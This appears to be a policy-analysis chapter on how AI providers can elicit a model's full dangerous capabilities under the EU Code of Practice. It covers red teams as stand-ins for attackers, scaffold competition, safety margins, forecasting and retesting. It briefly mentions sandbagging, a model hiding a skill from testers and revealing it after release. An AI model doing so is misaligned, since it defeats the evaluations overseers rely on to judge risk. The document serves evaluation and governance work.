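The Code refers to "known" integrations, which is narrower than "known or easy to discover". But signatories must also monitor their models after release. The suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use, and a recital encourages agreements with downstream companies to share information. A reasonable reading is that a signatory can't ignore a popular public product but doesn't have to uncover a private one. The Code is less clear about cases where a salesperson knows what a customer is building but the testers don't.

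"Cannot exclude" sounds like a strict standard, because almost any use is possible. A ban in the terms of service is weak evidence that a provider has excluded a use, since a criminal will ignore the ban. Identity checks and monitoring are stronger evidence. A provider that runs every agent on its own servers, with only its own tools, could reasonably claim to exclude an agent that depends on a customer's network scanner. The Code doesn't specify what level of control is enough.

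### When can a red team stand in for an attacker?

Redwood Research explains when a test score can serve as an upper bound. The developer has a red team stand in for the people who might misuse the model and get the best result it can on tasks that resemble the real harm. If the team scores 50% and no likely attacker could do better, then 50% is an upper bound on what those attackers could achieve on these tasks. The developer still has to argue from results on these tasks to the real harm.

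Redwood calls this "human-bounding" elicitation. It treats sandbagging as a separate problem, because a model that hides a skill from the red team might reveal it after release even if no attacker is more capable than the team.

Redwood's example compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with terrorists who work alone. The team probably outnumbers all of those terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Redwood concludes that the developer has to compare the red team's labour and skills with the attackers'. The comparison covers the model and the methods available at the time, so it can go out of date.

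The condition requires the team to do at least as well as the attacker, but a team can meet it in one respect and fail it in another.

Providers are usually more skilled than downstream builders because their engineers know the model well. But engineers who know how to build agents may not know how to attack a network. For example, a team that tested with only general coding agents might have missed what Booz Allen's attack harness added.

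Attackers often have more time than testers. A hundred contractors working for 20 business days put in 2,000 working days, as much as eight people working for a year, but some of the work has to happen in order because a team must see how one version fails before it can improve the next. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a survey of 18 people inside the company. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, while four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. These are only opinions, but they suggest that some people who knew the model expected several more weeks of scaffolding work to make a difference.

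A team also needs domain knowledge. Programmers might have got much weaker biology results from Mythos 5.1 than Anthropic's scientists did. Even experts can miss methods that suit a model better than a person. Redwood notes that agents in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An expert who made an agent work like a person could lower the agent's score.

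Private tools weaken one of Redwood's main assumptions. Redwood accepts that no red team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but points out that the team can read the same published research as a lone terrorist. This reasoning holds for an attacker who depends on published methods, but not for a criminal group with its own unpublished exploits or an intelligence agency that has spent years on its software.

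The number of attackers matters because together they can try more approaches than the team. Anthropic has a related goal for its safeguards. It wants its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Redwood's argument requires this kind of comparison, and a company can measure it. A provider could do the same for elicitation by publishing harmless tasks and paying any outsider who beats its score.

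### The best of many teams

Even if every outside team is only as good as the provider's, a large number of them will probably produce a better scaffold. Suppose separate teams build scaffolds for the same model, and their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The expected best score among n teams is:

expected best = 40 + 8 × m(n)

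Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.85 for three draws and 2.51 for 100.

| Number of teams | Expected best score | Chance that at least one team scores above 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 3 | 47% | 9% |
| 20 | 55% | 46% |
| 100 | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 66% | Over 99% |

Suppose the provider's capability threshold is 55%. If the provider has three teams build scaffolds, there is a 91% chance that none crosses the threshold. If 100 outside teams then work on the model, at least one very probably will.

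Part of this result, the provider's chance of having the best scaffold, doesn't depend on the bell curve. If the provider's three teams and the 100 outside teams are equally good and work independently, each of the 103 is equally likely to have the best scaffold, so the provider's chance is 3 in 103, or about 3%.

Real teams aren't independent, because they read the same papers and copy one another's code. If half the variance in scores came from things all the teams share, the expected best score would be about 45% for three teams and 54% for 100, so the gap would shrink from 13 points to 9.

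The model also leaves out differences in skill. Most criminals are probably worse at building scaffolds than a provider's engineers, and a few specialists may be much better. Some of the 8-point spread could be luck in the test, and if so, the best of 100 measured scores overstates how good that scaffold is. The bell curve may also be wrong at the top end, because one clever idea could add 30 points or the tasks could limit how high any scaffold can score.

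Most of the 100 builders want to sell a product or win a benchmark, and their scaffolds help an attacker only if the attacker can get them. If the best scaffold is public, even a lone attacker can use it, so the tests must match the best of all 100 builders. If every builder keeps its work private, the tests need to match only the best of the malicious teams, which might number close to three.

The standard deviation of 8 points is invented for the example, and the real spread could be larger. For instance, two of the AI models that built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini had average scores 31 points apart.

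### Cost and proportionality

The most practical objection to a demanding standard is its cost. A full run of Fennick's cyber test costs €20,000 for one scaffold, so testing 100 scaffolds would cost €2 million. Fennick could instead try each scaffold five times on eight of the 40 targets, for €80,000 in total, and run the full test on the best three, for another €60,000. However, the short test would sometimes discard the best scaffold. Labour would also be expensive, because Fennick's engineers spent about one person-week on each scaffold. At that rate, 100 scaffolds would take one engineer about two years, unless an AI model did much of the work.

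Time before a release is also limited. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that testing just before release tempts companies to rush. A provider can reduce this pressure by building most of its scaffolds on earlier versions of the model.

Under the Code, effort should depend on risk. One recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the systemic risk, and another allows small companies to comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate. A provider doesn't need to test a model with 100 scaffolds if it scores 5% against a threshold of 60%.

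Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2024. It admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, but considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

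That is a sensible way to save money, but it is somewhat circular, because the provider uses the weak test to measure the model's distance from the threshold. A provider can partly avoid this by measuring how much better elicitation raised the scores of earlier models. If it never added more than 30 points, a model that scores 55 points below the threshold is probably safe to leave without stronger elicitation. This argument weakens as models approach their thresholds, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

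A provider that doesn't want to pay for more elicitation can adopt the stronger safeguards instead. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is no longer in force, the company would by default treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. This limits the cost of testing, but the provider takes on the burden of the safeguards.

### Can a test be too strong?

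A test that combines the best scaffold, an unlimited budget and expert guidance may simulate an attacker who doesn't exist. If the provider restricts the model on that basis, defenders who would use it to repair software lose access, and the model may refuse researchers' ordinary biology questions. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly weakening a model's value for medicine. It also defines elicitation in terms of what people can "likely" attain, which is a reason not to assume the best scaffold, budget and guidance all at once. Anthropic similarly intends its well-resourced weapons team to be realistic for actual threat actors.

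This is a good argument against basing a decision only on the most extreme setup, but a weaker one against testing that setup at all. A provider can report one score for the described attacker and another for the strongest system its teams could build. If both are below the threshold, the choice of standard doesn't affect the decision. If only the second is above it, the decision depends on which standard the provider uses, and the provider can ask how likely an attacker is to obtain such a system.

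### Does better access make up for fewer teams?

Providers can use helpful-only versions of a model, fine-tune its weights and consult the people who trained it. Most outsiders can do none of this, so a few of a provider's teams might match many outside teams.

In the example, the internal teams would need a mean score of about 53%, instead of 40%, for the best of three to match the best of 100 outside teams on average. An advantage that large is possible when refusals are the main obstacle. It is less likely when the outsiders have a better way of managing memory or a specialised tool, since access to the weights provides neither. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, outsiders claim to have come close to a perfect score with an open-source harness.

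Internal teams also have less reason to keep looking than attackers, who continue until the attack works. A provider's team may stop when the score looks stable and the release date is near.

### Tools that are dangerous on their own

Some of an attacker's tools, such as protein design software, would do much of the damage without the model. When a test includes one of these tools, a high score is weak evidence about the model, and restricting the model won't help much.

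Measuring uplift helps, but the result depends on which tools the attacker has without the model. In OpenAI's tier for help to novices with biological and chemical weapons, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives, as an example baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates stop the baseline from rising each time somebody releases a more dangerous tool. But a design program released in 2025 isn't part of OpenAI's baseline, so a test may credit the model with help that came from the program.

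A provider could run both comparisons. Suppose a team succeeds in 10% of attempts with 2021 tools, 45% with current tools, and 50% with current tools and the model. The success rate has risen 40 points since 2021, but the model accounts for only 5 of them. The 40-point rise shows how dangerous the situation has become, and the 5-point rise shows how much the provider could prevent by restricting its model.

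### How access changes the answer

Publishing a model's weights makes every standard harder to meet. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, so a test without fine-tuning may not match even a modest attacker. The provider can't limit attempts, see what people build or recall the copies. Redwood doubts that a developer can assemble a red team that represents the entire machine-learning research community, which is roughly who would work on a popular open model.

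For a model that stays on the provider's servers, Redwood suggests repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works because the provider can still respond if the score rises. Once the weights are published, a later test might only reveal a danger that the provider can no longer remove. The standard of matching the strongest downstream system is therefore most relevant to models with published weights, even though no team can fully meet it. A provider that wants to publish weights needs a much wider safety margin than one that sells access.

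Developers of open models sometimes reply that an equally capable model is already available for download, so theirs adds little risk. The Code applies similar reasoning to security, where signatories don't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than one with public weights, but it makes no such exception for elicitation. The claim of equal capability also needs careful testing, because weak elicitation could make the new model appear no better than the old one. Anthropic allows arguments that compare its models' risks with those of other AI systems. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

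Restricting access to vetted customers reduces the number of builders, but that alone lowers the expected best score only slightly. In the example, going from 100 teams to 20 lowers it from 60% to 55%. The restriction helps more by keeping out many people with bad intentions and by letting the provider watch what the others build and cut off their access. The provider could then reasonably base its tests on what these customers have built and on what a criminal with a stolen account could do.

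General access through an API falls between these cases. Any paying customer can build a scaffold, and a criminal can open several accounts to get around a rate limit. But the provider can still add safeguards after release, and customers can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that service.

If a restricted model's weights are stolen, whoever has them can use the model as if it were open. A signatory's security, if it works as the Code intends, stops a group of about ten professionals with €1 million, so anyone who steals the weights probably has more skill or money than that. A test for the theft scenario should therefore assume a stronger builder than such a group.

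## How can a test allow for scaffolds that do not exist yet?

A provider may keep a model on sale for a year or more after testing it. Even if the tests used a scaffold as good as the best one available on release day, developers keep improving scaffolds, so the same model can become more capable without new training.

Builders improve their scaffolds as they learn a model's weaknesses, and new tools appear. Inference also gets cheaper, so an attacker can buy more of it for the same money. In UK AISI's example of hacking exercises, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 points. If prices halved twice and that trend held, an attacker spending the same amount would gain about 11 points without any new techniques.

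A provider can measure the effect of falling prices before release by testing with budgets well above what attackers can afford today. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets, because the high end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low end shows what poorer ones could. As prices fall, poorer actors can afford more of the tested range. The researchers also warn that a small fixed budget may understate the capabilities of newer models by more than it did those of older ones.

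Better scaffolds and tools are harder to allow for, because nobody can test with software that doesn't exist.

### Two early measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put very different improvements on one scale. They looked at tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test don't mean the same thing. The researchers therefore estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG:

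CEG = C′ / C

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is C′ divided by C. C is the computation that trained the model, and C′ is the computation a developer would need to train a model that scores as well without the improvement as the original does with it. In one case, a small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a trained checker picked the best. This beat a model that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the CEG was above 26.

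Most of the improvements had a CEG above 5, and some had a CEG above 20. The highest figure in the main table, over 3,900, was for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. That figure overstates the gain because it measures how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training optimised. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, although some methods made the model around 100 times as expensive to run.

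A provider needs to know how many points a later improvement might add to a model's score, and the conversion differs for every test. On one mathematics test, roughly 200 times more training computation raised the score by 20 points. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, an improvement equivalent to 5 times more training computation (a CEG of 5) is worth about 6 points on that test, and a CEG of 20 is worth about 11.

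Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. A high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can simply mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. The measure often doesn't work for agents, because a model without tools can't do the tasks at all.

In March 2024, METR measured the gain in points. It ran versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or cloning a simple web game, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. The table shows the main GPT-4 results with 95% confidence intervals.

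| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 | METR's most sophisticated | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training, which teaches a raw model to follow instructions, among other things, improved performance about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work, which included better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step, added only 8 points, and that gain was not statistically significant.

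A provider that tests the finished model has already captured most of the effect of post-training, so the 8 points are the better guide to what outsiders might add. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once the model has been competently trained as an agent. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried a limited set of techniques without full access to the model, and its tasks were not specifically tests of dangerous capabilities.

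### Gains in newer models

Newer models have also improved without retraining. For example, OpenAI changed two harness settings, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) provides an example from November. The researchers used an automated process to develop a harness on one set of jobs, then tested it unchanged on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve another model through further training. Replacing the default harness with this one raised the average score from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2, both of which had been in use since at least July. Because the researchers didn't tune the harness on this benchmark, overfitting probably explains less of the gain than it might in other experiments.

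Scaffolds may also bring smaller gains in future. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers now train models inside coding agents, so the models learn skills that scaffolds used to supply: planning, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop.

A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* similarly guesses that untapped capability has shrunk or stayed stable since GPT-4, but thinks more may remain on messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Testers could estimate how much by assuming that better elicitation would make the model as good at messy tasks as at the kind it trained on. If the commenter is right, later scaffolds may add less to hacking, where a program can often check the result, than to planning a biological project.

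Open-weight models may gain more than these arguments suggest, because outsiders can retrain them to work with a new harness. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), adding a harness only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. For one small Qwen model, training with the harness gave success rates 21 to 23 points higher. A test that adds a better scaffold to an open model without retraining it could therefore miss much of what a skilled builder could get from the model.

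### Leaving a margin

The simplest precaution is to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires a safety margin but gives no figure.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) borrows the idea of a safety factor from engineering, where fasteners on critical structures may have a factor of four or more. But engineers can break bolts to measure their strength, and a bolt twice as strong carries twice the load. Applying a safety factor of four to a 50% threshold on a hacking test would lower the threshold to 12.5%, and nobody knows whether that is sensible.

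A company can also build the margin into the test. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting the threshold well below human expert level, for example halfway to it.

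A safety margin is easy to apply, but its size is a guess without data on how much later scaffolds improve performance. A margin that is too small can make a dangerous model look safe, and one that is too large leads the provider to restrict harmless models. The provider usually chooses the size and would also pay for the safeguards, so it has a financial reason to choose a small margin.

### Forecasting from past gains

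A provider can base its margin for future scaffolds on evidence by rerunning old tests on older models with current scaffolds. It needs access to the old models, the same tasks, and enough releases to show a pattern.

Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, tried to estimate a trend from published results in 2024, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different improvements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer that has kept its old models and tests could do this more easily than anyone else.

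Even good data may lead to a wrong forecast, because gains can come in jumps. Sol gained 25 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.4 points from a better coding scaffold. Their average, about 13 points, would have been a poor forecast for either model.

Developers' frameworks contain little about such forecasts. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework only 25% on this point because its developer promised to account for the uncertainty but didn't say how large it was.

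Measure 4.2 of the Code (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires a signatory to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable. An honest forecast can therefore delay a release, which gives companies a reason not to examine future risks too closely.

### Retesting when something changes

A provider can retest a model when new scaffolds appear, and so measure their effect instead of guessing it in advance. For this to help, the provider needs to notice new scaffolds, keep its test ready to run again, and still be able to restrict the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how customers use a model and can block risky uses.

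For example, the changelog for Epoch AI's public coding benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, records a major upgrade of the scaffolding, environments and token limits on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number and retested key models, which helps readers avoid mistaking a better setup for a better model.

Retesting fails if the best scaffold is private, because the provider won't know to test again. Retesting may also come too late. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered after wide deployment may reveal that the developer released the model without sufficient safeguards.

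The time between tests determines how much the margin has to cover. If gains arrive steadily:

margin = gain per month × (months between tests + months needed to respond)

Suppose a model gains 12 points a year, the provider tests it every six months, and running the test and adding safeguards takes two months. The margin then has to be 8 points, to cover eight months of gains. Testing more often would allow a smaller margin, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* recommends more frequent inspections where a large margin is impractical. If the model's weights are public, the provider cannot respond later, so the margin has to cover every future gain.

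### A worked example

A provider's threshold is 50%. Its new model scores 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 40%, about what 240 independent tasks would give. Comparable models gained 12 points after release.

The provider adds the 12 points to the upper limit of 40% and gets 52%. It should act as if the model had crossed the threshold and add the stronger safeguards or restrict access. Adding the gain to the score itself would have given 46%, without allowing for the chance that the test underestimated the model.

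If comparable models had gained only 5 points, the total would be 45%. The provider could then release the model without the stronger safeguards, as long as it kept watching for new scaffolds. It would need those safeguards if the gain were 10 points or more.

These sums treat the forecast as certain. Suppose it has a margin of error of 8 points, compared with 6 for the test score. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin of error is √(6² + 8²) = 10 points.

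| Calculation | Gain of 12 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Score plus gain | 46% | 39% |
| Upper limit of the score plus gain | 52% | 45% |
| Score plus gain, plus the combined margin of error | 56% | 49% |

The decisions stay the same, but the model with the smaller expected gain is now only one point below the threshold.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises testing a larger sample when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. With 1,000 tasks and the same score of 34%, the upper limit would fall to about 37%. Adding the forecast gain of 12 points would give 49%, but the total is still about 55% once the provider includes the uncertainty in the forecast. The larger sample would therefore not justify releasing the model, and better data on past gains would help more than extra tasks.

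The provider should also check that the older models started from similar scores. A model whose score rose from 10% to 22% may be a poor guide to one that starts at 34%.

### Do models that write scaffolds shorten a test's life?

Models can write scaffolds for one another, so a new release can make older models more capable too. On one platform that Qian and colleagues used, GPT-5.4-mini scored 14 points higher with scaffolds built by stronger models than with one it built itself, although some scaffolds did part of the work themselves. A provider that tested the model only with its own scaffold would have missed that gain.

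The harness in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* also came from an automated process and worked with two different models. If such searches become routine, the time between a model's release and the first much better scaffold could shrink from months to days.

Providers can use the same method before release by having their strongest model write scaffolds for the new one. This would capture much of what an outsider could build at that time, but not the scaffolds that later models might write. The release of a clearly stronger coding model is therefore a good reason to retest older models, even if nobody has published a new scaffold for them.

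Automated scaffold building probably shortens the useful life of a test, but the size of the effect is unknown. The measured gains come from harmless tasks, and automated builders will have less to add if developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds once did.

### How often do developers promise to retest?

Developers now state intervals mostly for their reports. OpenAI sets an interval of six months for deciding whether to update its Model Reports, and Anthropic sets one of three to six months for its Risk Reports. Neither company promises to rerun its capability tests with the latest scaffolds at those intervals.

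The Code comes closer because it requires signatories to base their six-monthly update for the most capable models on a full risk assessment. However, they may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and a company could decide that an old test result is still appropriate without checking whether new scaffolds would change it.

The exceptions in Measure 7.6 leave another gap. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, but it may need a new test to know that. Once a company has released stronger models, an older one may no longer be among its most capable, so the six-month rule would no longer cover it, even if customers still use it and scaffolds for it are improving. The company must still update after a material change, but it has to notice the change first.

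Retesting at a fixed interval also has drawbacks, as Anthropic found with its former three-month interval. Staff may spend weeks documenting a model that people still use in the same way. Retesting only after certain events avoids some of that work, but somebody has to define those events in advance.

Measure 7.2 requires signatories to list in the Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the case for a model's safety would no longer hold, and a new scaffold could be one of them. Fennick's model F3 solved 21 practice targets, and the next risk tier starts at 24. Fennick could write that its case no longer holds if F3 solves two more targets with any new scaffold, and test F3 with the best public agents every month. These monthly checks could be light automated tests, followed by a full assessment only if F3 reaches 23.
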